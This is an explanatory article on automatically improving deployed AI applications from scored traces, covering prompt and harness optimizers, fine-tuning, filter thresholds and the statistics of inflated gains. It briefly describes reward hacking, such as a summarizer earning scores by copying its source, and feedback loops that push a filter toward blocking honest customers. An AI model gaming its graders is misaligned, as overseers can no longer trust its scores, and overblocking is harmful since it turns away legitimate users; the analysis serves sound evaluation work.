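# Automatic improvement of AI applications from scored production data, and whether the gains generalize

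## How scored production data is turned into changes

Automatic improvement of an AI application means using software to rewrite parts of a deployed system based on scores given to its past work. The system includes a large language model, the prompts that instruct it, the tools it can call, and the code and filters around it. Each run produces a trace, which is a stored record of the input, the intermediate steps and the output. A rule, a person or a second language model scores the trace. An optimizer, usually a procedure built around a language model, then proposes changes and keeps the ones that score better.

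Many engineers still do this work by hand. They wait for complaints, reproduce the fault, edit a prompt and hope that nothing else broke. Automation reduces the work in each round, so a team can run many more rounds. It also selects which changes to ship by their score, which can rise for reasons that have little to do with how well the application will serve people in the future.

A change can be made to the model's weights or to the harness, meaning everything around a fixed model that shapes its work: prompts, tools, memory, skills and control code. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes harness changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than weight changes, but less stable. The startup Haize Labs sold a commercial version of the loop under the name "Robustify", according to its home page, *Build AI Systems You Can Trust*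 (2025).

### One turn of the loop

In a hypothetical example, a customer tells an online furniture shop's support chatbot that two of her four dining chairs arrived cracked and that she wants a refund for those two. The trace contains her messages, the order lookup, the passage of the returns policy that the bot retrieved, the refund command, the reply, and the version number of the prompt then in use.

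To score the run, a fixed rule first checks the payments database for a refund of the right amount. The database is more important than the bot's reply because a bot can announce a refund that never happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for this reason. A judge, which is a language model instructed to score outputs, rates whether the bot explained itself clearly and followed the policy.

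A team can't tell what to fix from low scores alone, so it groups the failures. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) recommends reading about 50 failing traces, describing each error in free text, and only then sorting the descriptions into categories. In its example of an apartment-leasing assistant, "suggested a tour time that wasn't available" and "failed to cancel the original appointment" both go under scheduling. In the furniture shop, 19 of 50 failures might involve partial returns, where the bot refunds either the whole order or nothing. People usually have to check such groups. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) notes that an expert's correction may reflect a preference or a quirk of the workflow rather than an error.

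The team now pulls 600 of August's conversations about returns and splits them into three sets. The optimizer is given 300, the search set, and searches for changes that raise the score on them. Another 100, the validation set, are used to choose among candidates, but their details are withheld from the optimizer. The last 200, the held-out set, are not used to propose or choose anything, and the team scores them only once, at the end.

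The optimizer reads the failing traces and writes candidates, which are proposed versions of the application or of one part of it. One candidate adds a paragraph to the prompt telling the bot to list the returned items before it works out a refund. Another changes the refund tool to require item numbers. Each candidate then runs on the search cases in a test copy of the shop's systems, where no real money moves, and the rule and the judge score the new outputs. One run per case is often too few, because the same bot can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic calculates that a 75% chance of success per attempt gives only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

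An acceptance gate is the rule that decides whether a candidate replaces the current version. The shop's gate might require a candidate to score two points higher on the validation set, issue no refund above the legal limit, and pass a regression suite, which is a set of cases the bot already handles. The choice of cases matters as much as the threshold. Anthropic's guide warns that a team which tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. If the shop's cases included only customers who deserved a refund, it would likewise get a bot that gives refunds too readily.

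A candidate that passes goes to a small part of the traffic, say 5% of customers for two weeks, while the old version serves the rest. The team rolls back if complaints rise. Otherwise, it increases the share and uses the new version's traces in the next round of improvement. The degree of automation varies. In OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, the system writes up the proposed changes for a coding agent, and teams commonly start by having a developer approve the result before it goes in.

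### A documented case

OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a tutorial written with the consultancy Bain, gives the code, the scoring rules and a log for a loop of this kind. The setting is the drafting of documents for drug regulators, cut down to one job: summarizing sections of a filing for an injectable drug. The starting prompt just tells the model to produce a summary. Four graders score each summary from 0 to 1:

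- A rule computes the share of the section's chemical names that reappear exactly in the summary. The pass mark is 0.8.
- A rule checks length against a target of 100 words. It gives full marks from 80 to 120 words and nothing from 220 words up. The pass mark is 0.85.
- A similarity measure compares the summary with the section, with a pass mark of 0.85.
- A judge, GPT-4.1, rates how well the summary preserves the technical facts, again with a pass mark of 0.85.

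A prompt passes on a section if three of the four graders pass its summary or if their average score reaches 0.85. If it fails, a second model receives the old prompt, the section, the summary and the reasons for failure, and writes a new prompt. The new prompt is then used to summarize the same section, and the graders score the result, for up to three attempts. The system saves every version so the team can return to an earlier one.

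The scores in the tutorial's log can't show whether rewriting the prompt helped or hurt, because the first and last prompts were scored on different sections and never run on the same cases. The tutorial nonetheless concludes that the method worked. On the first section, the starting prompt averaged 0.805 and failed. Two rewrites later, the gate accepted a prompt that averaged 0.762, because three graders now passed it. The final prompt, version 5, averaged 0.802 over three sections, slightly below the starting prompt's average on its only section.

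The final prompt is also odd because it tells a summarization assistant not to paraphrase, summarize or omit anything. This is partly because the optimizer's instructions call for a prompt that preserves all explicit information. The scoring also allowed this, since three of the graders reward closeness to the source, only the length rule penalizes copying, and the gate tolerates one failure. Version 5 scored exactly 3.000 out of 4 on the last section. A word-for-word copy of a long section could get the same score, with full marks for names, similarity and fidelity and zero for length, but the log has no breakdown by grader.

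OpenAI says this version of the loop risked overfitting to the graders' immediate feedback, and offers a second version built on GEPA, a more elaborate search algorithm. In the code for the second version, the validation cases are the first tenth of the training cases, although the tutorial describes the candidates as trained on one dataset and validated on another. Neither version runs on live traffic. Both use a fixed file of about 70 sections instead of a stream of requests, and the logged run covers five of those sections. The tutorial therefore documents the mechanism well but gives almost no evidence on whether the gains last. The code also depends on a testing platform that OpenAI has been winding down and plans to shut down on November 30, 2026, according to its *Deprecations*.

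### Where scores come from

The five usual sources of scores differ enough that the choice among them shapes what the loop can learn.

| Source | Cost | Delay | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Almost nothing | None | Every trace, but only what a rule can state | Rejects good answers in an unexpected form |
| Judge | One or more model calls | Seconds to minutes | Every trace, if the budget allows | Departs from expert opinion in systematic ways |
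| Expert label | Highest | Days or longer | A small sample | Experts disagree, or record a preference |
| Thumbs up or down | Almost nothing | Minutes | The few users who click | Overweights severe cases, gives no reason |
| Behaviour, such as retention | Little to collect | Weeks or months | Every user of the application | Moves with price and season as well as quality |

Scoring by rules is usually safe, but the scores can be wrong by a wide margin. Anthropic's guide reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark whose grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After a researcher fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

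Judges can rate qualities that no rule can express, such as tone or completeness, but they have faults. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of the judge's prompt, a preference for long answers, a preference for the judge's own outputs, and poor calibration. *Fuzzing in the GenAI Era* (Tang, 2025) adds that swapping the order of two answers can change the verdict. A team can measure some of these faults by having an expert label the same traces, but overall agreement is a poor measure of a judge. If 95% of traces are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 95% of the time and never finds a failure. OpenAI's flywheel guide therefore computes separately how many of the expert's failures the judge catches and how many of the passes it recognizes. The guide tunes the judge's prompt on one part of the labelled traces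 and keeps about 40% for a single final check.

Teams check other kinds of scores against expert labels, but expert labels are scarce. Adobe tried to label nearly every question that customers put to one of its assistants, found this unsustainable as use grew, and switched to labelling a sample chosen to cover the main patterns. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easier to collect, but Anthropic's guide calls such feedback "sparse and self-selected", and users rarely explain what went wrong. Data on user behaviour avoids this self-selection but is the least direct measure of how well the application did its task. For example, a customer may stay with the furniture shop because the sofas are cheap, not because the assistant was helpful.

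Any of these scores can come from an evaluator, a check that runs after the reply has gone out and feeds dashboards, tests and the optimizer. A live filter, or guardrail, runs before the user sees the reply and can block it. hamel.dev's *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* says filters typically have a few milliseconds to run, which favours simple checks for things like leaked personal data or malformed code. An evaluator that wrongly fails a good reply adds some noise to an average, but a filter that makes the same mistake keeps a good answer from a customer, and teams treat that as a production bug. hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs* therefore advises against using a slow or inconsistent judge as a live filter in almost all cases. Since a filter is part of the application, the optimizer may rewrite it too, so the score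 has to account for wrongly blocked replies.

### Why old scores cannot be reused

A year of scored conversations can't be used directly to test a candidate, because each stored score belongs to a particular output. The old bot's reply to the woman with the cracked chairs earned 40 points, but the candidate would write a different reply, and that score wouldn't apply to it. The logged input is still usable, but the candidate has to answer it again, and something has to score the new answer. In OpenAI's tutorial, the code reuses a stored score only when both the section and the summary are identical to an earlier pair.

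Rules and judges can score a new output within minutes. Experts can score new outputs too, but they have to read everything again. Thumbs ratings and retention data are available only after real users have tried the candidate, so a loop that tests fifty candidates overnight has to rely mostly on rules and judges.

Conversations are harder still to replay. Suppose the old bot asked "Which item is damaged?" and the customer wrote "the two chairs by the window". If the candidate opens by asking for an order number instead, her stored reply no longer answers the question, and the later messages in the trace no longer fit the conversation. A team can freeze the history up to some point and score only the candidate's next reply, but this misses whatever that reply would have led to. The team can instead have another language model play the customer, which tests of conversational agents often require,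 according to Anthropic's guide. The score then depends partly on how well that model imitates a real customer. The team also has to restore the surroundings, because stock levels, policies and the state of the order have changed since the original conversation. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes such a system at the video-editing company Descript. It replays real user projects and returns results in under six hours for each change of model.

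Rerunning logged requests can't test cases the log never contained. Customers who gave up on the bot in spring and now telephone instead are missing from the August log, and they may be the people it served worst. The log also lacks requests that nobody has sent yet. Tang argues that an application can pass every case in a finite test set and still fail on a slightly different wording of one of them. Teams can generate extra cases, for instance by asking a model to write a message for each combination of channel, purpose and customer type. This widens coverage only in the directions the team thought of.

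### Three gaps

Suppose the shop's optimizer has finished and the winning candidate has gone live. Four measurements, on a scale of 0 to 100, might come out like this:

| Cases | Scorer | Score | Drop from the line above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search set (August) | Judge | 86 | |
| Held-out set (August) | Judge | 80 | 6: selection gap |
| September's traffic | Judge | 74 | 6: shift gap |
| The same September traffic | Experts | 66 | 8: judge gap |

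The selection gap is the drop in score from the cases the optimizer worked on to fresh cases of the same kind. The optimizer tried many candidates and kept the one that scored best on 300 conversations, and that score was partly luck. The candidate may also contain rules that are too specific to those conversations, such as one about dining chairs that doesn't help with wardrobes.

The shift gap is the further drop when the kind of input changes but the judge stays the same. In September, the shop adds a new range of beds, starts selling in another country and faces a courier strike. The resulting messages are shifted inputs, also called out-of-distribution inputs, because they differ from the search set in kind, difficulty or source. Even a carefully guarded held-out set from August can't reveal this gap. An extreme case is an attacker who studies the bot and writes messages to defeat it,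 because the inputs then change in response to the application. If the team tested with simulated customers, the difference between them and real customers is also part of this gap.

The judge gap is the difference between the judge's score and the score that people who know the work give the same conversations. The gap may predate the optimization, since a lenient judge would have overrated the previous version too, perhaps by the same 8 points. Overfitting to the judge is a narrower problem, in which the judge's score rises without a matching rise in the quality it is meant to measure, so the gap widens during optimization. Reward hacking is the crudest way to widen the gap. The application earns its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, as when a summarizer copies out its source.

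All three gaps describe one version's scores, so none of them measures the effect of the change. To measure that, the shop needs the old version's scores on September's conversations. If experts also rate the old version at 66, they detected no gain from the new prompt. The shop can make this comparison using the customers who still get the old version during the trial release, provided it assigned people to the two versions at random.

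## How the optimizers rewrite prompts, code and weights

An optimizer needs a way to propose changes and a way to decide which to keep. The simplest optimizers ask a language model what is wrong with a prompt and test its rewrites on a few dozen cases. The most elaborate give a coding agent the code, scores and traces of every earlier attempt and let it rewrite the program around the model. The results depend heavily on how much of the trace the optimizer can read. A score of 0.4 shows only that a run went badly, but the trace may show why, for example that the bot looked up the wrong order.

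### Critique and edit

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, which improves prompts for classifying text, such as detecting hate speech. It starts with a quickly drafted prompt and a set of labelled examples. In each step, the optimizer runs the prompt on 64 of the examples and collects the errors. It shows a language model the prompt and four errors at a time, and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have failed on them. A second call rewrites the prompt to address each reason, and a third produces two paraphrases of each rewrite, so each group of four errors yields twelve new prompts. The optimizer then picks eight at random from all the new prompts that came from the same parent, and tests only those.

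Running every candidate on every example would take too many model calls, so ProTeGi tests some prompts more than others. The main version next tests the prompt with the highest value of Q + c√(log t / N), where Q is the prompt's average score so far, N is the number of examples it has run on, t is the number of rounds of testing, and c is a constant, set to 2 in the experiments. This favors prompts that have scored well or have been tested on few examples. The four best prompts become the parents for the next step, and after six steps ProTeGi returns the one with the highest score. The published pseudocode doesn't compare parents with their own rewrites, so a step can replace a good prompt with a worse one.

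The critiques can also misidentify the problem with a prompt. One test task was to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk an AI system into breaking its own rules. The first prompt missed a message that asked for common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. According to the critique, the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the edited prompt detects messages about child grooming instead. It would catch this message but miss most other jailbreaks. Testing on further examples should eliminate such edits, provided the examples include other kinds of jailbreak.

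Pryzant and colleagues call the critiques "gradients", after the method that trains neural networks. In that method, a loss L measures the error in an output ŷ, and the gradient ∂L/∂θ gives the direction in which a change to the weights θ would raise the loss fastest. Training moves the weights a small step the other way. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, write the analogy out as three calls to a model, with the prompt in the place of θ. Suppose the furniture shop's bot refunded a whole order when the customer had complained about two chairs:

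1. The first call asks how the answer should change to get a better evaluation. The reply might be "refund the two chairs and leave the rest of the order alone". This critique stands in for ∂L/∂ŷ.
2. The second call asks how the prompt should change so that the answer improves in that way. The reply might be "tell the bot to list the returned items before it works out a refund". This stands in for ∂L/∂θ, and getting there from the first critique plays the part of the chain rule, ∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂ŷ · ∂ŷ/∂θ.
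3. The third call asks for a new prompt that takes the second critique into account. This stands in for the update θ′ = θ − α · ∂L/∂θ, where α is the size of the step.

The text version has no equivalent of the step size α. A small enough step against a true gradient lowers the loss on the examples used to compute it, but rewriting a prompt isn't guaranteed to. Experiments by Melcer and colleagues suggest that the gradient analogy doesn't explain how these methods behave. A rewritten prompt is better thought of as an informed guess that still needs testing.

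*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same three calls to applications with several parts. In the furniture shop, one model call might write a search query, another might summarize the returns policy the search finds, and a third might write the reply. The optimizer turns a complaint about the reply into a critique of the summary, then of the search query, and finally of the prompt that produced the query. Each step requires one more model call. If two later parts use the same summary, the optimizer collects critiques from both.

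In each of 12 rounds of the TextGrad prompt experiments, the optimizer drew three examples, joined their critiques and rewrote the prompt. GPT-4o supplied the feedback for the weaker GPT-3.5, so a team using this setup pays for the stronger model only during optimization. After each rewrite, the optimizer tested the new prompt on the validation set and kept it only if the score had risen. Melcer and colleagues call this validated selection, as opposed to naive selection, which keeps every rewrite. For an object-counting task, the starting prompt told the model to think step by step. The final prompt told it to list each item with its quantity and then add up the list, which should help with almost any counting question of that kind.

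### Searching over instructions and examples

An application with several model calls often gets a single score at the end, and that score doesn't show which call to fix. TextGrad uses a model to trace the problem back through the calls. MIPROv2 estimates each prompt's effect on the score statistically, by trying many combinations of prompts and recording which choices go with high scores. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, MIPRO, which works in three stages.

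The optimizer first collects worked examples to put in the prompts. It runs training inputs through the application and keeps the traces whose final score meets a threshold. It then splits each trace into one example per model call, with that call's input and output. This assumes that a good final answer came from good intermediate steps. If the bot wrote a poor search query but still answered well, the poor query becomes an example to imitate.

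Next, a language model writes several candidate instructions for each call. It works from summaries of the data and the program's code, along with some of the worked examples, so that the instructions suit each call's task.

The last stage searches for the best combination of instructions and examples. With 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for each call, an application with two calls has 324 × 324, or 104,976, possible combinations. MIPRO tries some of them on small random batches of cases and fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts a combination's score from those already tried. The surrogate, a tree-structured Parzen estimator, divides past trials into good ones and the rest, and favours choices that are more common among the good ones. At regular intervals, MIPRO runs the combination with the best average so far on the full training set, and it finally selects the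 one that scored highest on that set.

The surrogate works well with noisy scores, and it can detect when an instruction works only with a certain set of examples. But the options are fixed before the search begins, so if none of the 18 instructions mentions partial refunds, the search can't produce one that does. The search also requires many runs. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that MIPROv2's "heavy" setting, which uses the numbers above, took between 2,270 and 6,926 scored runs per task in benchmark tests.

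### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written critiques with a pool of candidates that are good at different things. It beat MIPROv2 on average in its developers' own benchmark tests. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Score the starting application on every case in the validation set and put it in the pool.
2. Choose a parent. For each validation case, find the candidates with the highest score on it. Among these, drop any that another candidate matches or beats on every case and beats on at least one. Draw from the rest at random, with odds proportional to the number of cases on which each is best.
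3. Pick one of the application's prompts, taking them in turn, and run the parent on three cases from the search set. Save the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message or a list of documents that a search failed to find.
4. Show a language model the prompt, the traces and the feedback. Have it work out what went wrong and write a new prompt.
5. Run the new version on the same three cases. Discard it unless its average score beats the parent's.
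6. Score a surviving version on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget of scored runs is gone, then return the candidate with the highest validation average.

Suppose the furniture shop's pool holds three prompts, with these scores on four validation cases:

| Prompt | Partial refund | Late delivery | Warranty claim | Change of address | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
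| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.650 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.550 |

Prompt C ties with A for best on the partial refund, but A does better on the other three cases, so the optimizer drops C. A is best on three cases and B on one, so it picks A as the next parent with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. An optimizer that always edited the top scorer would choose A and never build on what makes B good at warranty claims.

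Suppose GEPA draws B, which scores 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 on three search cases, an average of 0.5. The feedback on the first case reads "refunded the whole order; customer reported two damaged chairs". The language model adds a paragraph to B about listing the returned items, creating a new prompt, D, which scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3 on the same three cases. D's average of 0.6 is higher than B's, so it moves on to the validation set and scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. D has kept B's strength on warranty claims and come close to A on refunds. If the budget ran out here, GEPA would return D, since its validation average of 0.675 is the highest in the pool.

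Three cases give only a rough comparison between a rewrite and its parent. If the parent passes each case half the time, a rewrite that changes nothing will still score higher in about 34% of comparisons, and one that raises the pass rate to 70% will score higher in only 54%. GEPA can tolerate these mistakes because the test takes only six runs. Most of the runs go to validation. Agrawal and colleagues used 300 validation cases for a task of answering questions from Wikipedia articles, so each accepted candidate took 306 runs. Their total of 6,871 runs allowed about 21 accepted candidates at most.

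The instructions for step 4 tell the model to put any niche facts about the task into the new prompt, because the application may not have access to them later. A prompt could pick up the shop's returns policy this way, but it also picks up details from individual cases. For example, the prompt that GEPA wrote for the Wikipedia task gives "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as a sample search query.

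An optional step merges two candidates that share an ancestor but have improvements to different prompts, keeping the improved prompts from each. The merged version can combine a better search query with a better reply.

Databricks' *MLflow Prompt Optimization (beta)* documents a commercial version in which judges can supply the scores. In one example, GPT-5 writes the revisions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the answers are correct. Another starts with the one-line prompt "Answer this question" and ends with five numbered rules. One rule gives Tokyo, Rome and Paris as sample answers, and another mentions "geographic and historical facts", so a general-purpose prompt now reflects the subject of the examples used to optimize it.

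For runs that take too long, Databricks suggests using fewer examples or capping the number of scored calls, for example at 100. That cap is about a third of the calls used for a single accepted candidate in the Wikipedia test. A small budget may not improve the prompt at all. In one example from *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA returned the starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", unchanged. MIPROv2 returned a new 60-word prompt that scored 47.4% on the test set, below the original's 50.2%.

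### Searching over code

A prompt can instruct the shop's bot to look up the order before it issues a refund, but the bot may still skip the lookup, whereas code can run it every time. Code can also select which past conversations to show the model, or use a second model call to check the first call's output. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) classifies methods that search over such code by which parts of the harness they may change and what role the language model has in the search. In many designs, a fixed program chooses which version to modify and calls a model only to write the next variation.

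*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) leaves nearly all of those decisions to a coding agent. The search begins with a few working harnesses. A program scores each one on the search set and saves its code, scores and traces in its own folder. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, reads through the folders with ordinary file tools, infers what went wrong and writes new harnesses, each a single Python file. A short script checks that the new code loads and runs, and the program then scores and saves the harnesses that pass in the same way. A typical run has 20 rounds and tests about 60 harnesses.

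The search keeps every version that runs and has no rule for choosing a parent, so the agent can go back to any earlier version, including the failures. At the end, the search returns every harness that no other harness beats on both accuracy and the amount of text it feeds to the model, and a team can choose among them.

Lee and colleagues estimate that earlier optimizers worked with between 100 and 30,000 tokens (word pieces) of information per step, while testing one harness can generate up to 10 million. No model can take in that much at once, so the agent has to choose which files to open. In one ten-round search, it read a median of 82 files per round, about 40% of them code and 40% traces. The traces seem to matter a great deal. In a comparison on text classification, withholding them cut the median accuracy of the proposed harnesses from 50.0% to about 35%.

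The log of that ten-round search, on difficult command-line tasks, shows the agent comparing its own attempts. The starting harness solved 64.4%. The first two candidates had different bug fixes but the same kind of prompt change, and scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The agent concluded that the prompt change had lowered the scores by leading the model to delete files it still needed. The third candidate restored the old prompt, kept only the first candidate's bug fixes and scored 63.3%. Three more attempts to change how the model finishes a task or waits for output also lowered the score. The seventh candidate, the best of the run, left the existing logic alone and added about 80 lines of code that list the installed languages, tools and files before the model starts work.

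The agent's explanation is plausible, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it. A difference of 5.6 points is about five tasks in ninety, and scores can also vary between runs of the same harness. An agent that reads everything can also give a convincing explanation for random variation, so its diagnoses need the same testing as its code.

People still shape the search by writing the agent's instructions and choosing the cases in the search set. Lee and colleagues found that rewording the instructions had a larger effect than changing the number of rounds, and they recommend a few short trial runs to get the wording right. They also suggest building the search set from cases that are hard for the baseline, such as those it gets wrong, which leaves more room for improvement. But some of those failures happened by chance, so even an unchanged harness would do better on a second try. The team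 therefore has to rerun the baseline on the chosen cases before comparing anything with it.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) also searches on hard cases, in this case programming tasks that the model never solved during the preceding round of training. Its instructions to the proposing agent include the starting harness's success rate on those tasks as a fair baseline. The agent adds one new mechanism at a time and can read the correct fixes, which a team working from production traces often doesn't have. *HarnessFlow* (2026) arranges its attempts in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search to divide its effort between refining good harnesses and exploring neglected ones. With 15 refinement attempts per benchmark, it scored 3.95 points higher than Meta-Harness on average.

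### Changing the weights

Much like MIPRO, fine-tuning on scored traces starts by keeping the traces that score above a threshold, but it uses them to train the model instead of pasting them into a prompt. Training makes the outputs in those traces more probable by adjusting the weights θ to maximize the sum of log p(y | x; θ) over the kept pairs of input x and output y. Because these outputs already have scores, a team can train directly on the production log and needs no new runs until it tests the result.

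The model also learns whatever else the high-scoring replies have in common. If the judge scores long answers higher, the selected traces will be long, and so will the new model's replies. Ren and colleagues distinguish training on a model's own demonstrations, on its own evaluations, and on experience from its environment. A loop that uses a judge built on the same model to select customer conversations combines the last two, because real customers supply the questions and the model scores its own answers.

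Reinforcement learning needs fresh outputs from the model. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers the same input several times and a scorer marks each answer. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 3 of 12 answers pass, each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 12 pass or all 12 fail, every advantage is zero, so the input provides no training signal.

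Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which they ran for 500 steps with 12 answers to each of four inputs per step, for a total of 24,000 scored runs. GRPO needs so many partly because it learns from the score alone, without the error messages and judge's comments that GEPA passes to the model that rewrites the prompt. However, GRPO can change behaviour that is hard to put into an instruction. Most of the GRPO runs trained small add-on matrices and left the original weights unchanged. A team could undo the change by removing the add-on, but couldn't find out what the model had learned by reading the matrices.

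Some newer methods train the optimizer instead of the application. *RLPE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write prompts. *Harness-R1* (2026) trains a model to edit harness code, rewarding it according to how much each edit helps an agent whose weights stay fixed. Engineers can read the prompt or code that the application receives, but nobody can read the reasons for it in the optimizer's weights.

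### Tightening a filter

Many live filters give each request a risk score and block those above a threshold. An optimizer can tighten such a filter by lowering the threshold. This change is easy to make and test because it is an exception to the rule that old scores cannot be reused. Moving the threshold doesn't change a stored request's risk score, so a team can try a hundred thresholds on last month's log without running the application again. Someone does need to label which requests were violations.

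As an invented example, suppose that 100 out of 10,000 requests to the furniture shop's bot are attempts at fraud. A stricter threshold raises the detection rate from 80% to 90%, and raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 4% of legitimate requests:

| | Old threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Legitimate requests blocked, out of 9,900 | 99 | 396 |
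| Share of blocked requests that are violations | 45% | 19% |
| Correct decisions on all 10,000 requests | 98.8% | 95.9% |
| Correct decisions on a test set of 100 violations and 100 legitimate requests | 89.5% | 93.0% |

The stricter filter catches 10 more violations but blocks 297 more legitimate requests, or about 30 honest customers turned away for each extra fraudster caught. It is the better choice if missing a fraudster costs the shop more than about 30 times as much as turning away an honest customer. You can't decide this from the share of correct decisions, which counts both kinds of mistake equally.

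The last two rows also lead to opposite choices. Teams often test filters on roughly equal numbers of good and bad requests, since a random sample of traffic contains few violations. An optimizer that maximizes accuracy on such a test set will choose the stricter threshold, while one that maximizes accuracy on real traffic will keep the old one. The team can correct for this by weighting the test results to match the real mix of requests.

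Production feedback can also push a filter toward blocking more. When the filter misses a fraud, the loss appears in the accounts and someone records the failure, but a customer who is wrongly blocked may simply go to another shop. Unless people regularly review a random sample of blocked requests, the record will contain far more evidence of missed violations than of false alarms, and each round of optimization will tend to tighten the filter further.

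Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, without making the filter better at distinguishing fraud from honest requests. To improve that, the team has to change how the filter computes its risk score, either by rewriting its prompt, as ProTeGi does with the jailbreak filter, or by retraining it.

### Cost and readability

The table below gives the number of scored runs in one optimization. The figures for ProTeGi, TextGrad and Meta-Harness are calculated from published settings, while those for MIPROv2, GEPA and GRPO are reported by Agrawal and colleagues. If a change is readable, a person may spot a rule in it that fits only the search set. Lee and colleagues point out that hard-coded answers in harness code are visible on inspection, but their harnesses are 100 to 1,000 lines long, so inspecting them takes work.

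| Method | What it changes | Scored runs needed | Can a person read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProTeGi | One prompt | About 3,000 to 10,000 | Yes |
| TextGrad | Prompts or other text in the application | About 1,300 in the object-counting test | Yes |
| MIPROv2 | Instructions and worked examples | 2,270 to 6,926 | Yes, though the examples make prompts long |
| GEPA | Instructions for each model call | 1,839 to 7,051 | Yes |
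| Meta-Harness | Any code around the model | About 3,000 to 6,000, for 60 harnesses on 50 to 100 cases each | Yes, with a programmer's effort |
| Fine-tuning on selected traces | Model weights | None beyond the scored log | No, only the training examples |
| GRPO | Model weights | 24,000 | No |
| Threshold tightening | One number in a filter | None, but the logged requests need labels | Yes, though the number doesn't show whom it blocks |

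## What statistical theory says about a rising score

Suppose the furniture shop's optimizer writes 20 equally good prompts, each of which would pass 70% of conversations in the long run. The team tests each prompt on a separate batch of 100 conversations and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the winner will score about 78.6% on its test batch and about 70% on the next one. The entire 8.6-point drop is selection gap, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

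### Luck in the best score

With a true pass rate of 70% and 100 cases, the measured rate has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), which is 4.6 points. The error for a single prompt is zero on average, but the highest of 20 independent errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, or 8.6 points.

The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.03 for 4 to 1.77 for 16 (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). The number of cases matters more, since 400 conversations per prompt would halve the gap to 4.3 points.

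Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the true pass rates have a standard deviation of s and the measurements have a standard error of e, the genuine share of the lead is s² / (s² + e²) on average. With s at 3 points and 100 cases per prompt, the best of 20 prompts leads the average by about 10.2 points, of which only 3.1 are real. With 400 cases, the measured lead shrinks to about 7.0 points, but the real part grows to 4.5. Hu and Tang checked this kind of prediction in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. With 16 cases, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead held up on other cases, depending on the setting.

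Optimizers normally run all candidates on the same cases, which shrinks the gap. An easy batch raises every score together, so only the luck that differs between candidates affects the choice. If the candidates' scores have a correlation of ρ, the gap is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it from 8.6 points to 4.3. An unusually easy or hard batch can still make the winner's score too high or too low.

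An acceptance gate, which keeps a new prompt only if it scores higher than the current one, also biases measured gains upward, even with a single candidate. Suppose a new prompt is truly 4.6 points worse than the current one, and the comparison has a standard error of 4.6 points. The new prompt will still score higher about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will look 2.4 points better on average, which overstates the truth by 7 points. Bad candidates are common. In Hu and Tang's instrumented runs, after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace.

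Repeated rounds can widen the gap, partly because each round is another chance for a lucky score. The optimizer also writes later candidates after seeing how earlier ones did on the same cases, so it can build on whatever happened to work there. But a version with a lucky score is also harder to beat, which may block bad changes along with good ones. In a pre-registered study, Hu and Tang ran loops that kept any rewrite with a higher score. With 16 validation cases, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out cases by 13 to 20 points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

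They also tested GEPA, an optimizer that keeps a pool of prompts with different strengths. With 16 validation cases, GEPA's validation score for sorting questions by type rose by 38.8 points, but the true gain was 19.2. For queries from bank customers, the score rose by 18.8 points and the true gain was 1.2. With 256 cases, the measured and true gains differed by at most 3 points. But GEPA's true gains were about the same with either number of cases, partly because small sets left more of the budget for searching. So an inflated score doesn't by itself mean that the optimizer chose a bad prompt.

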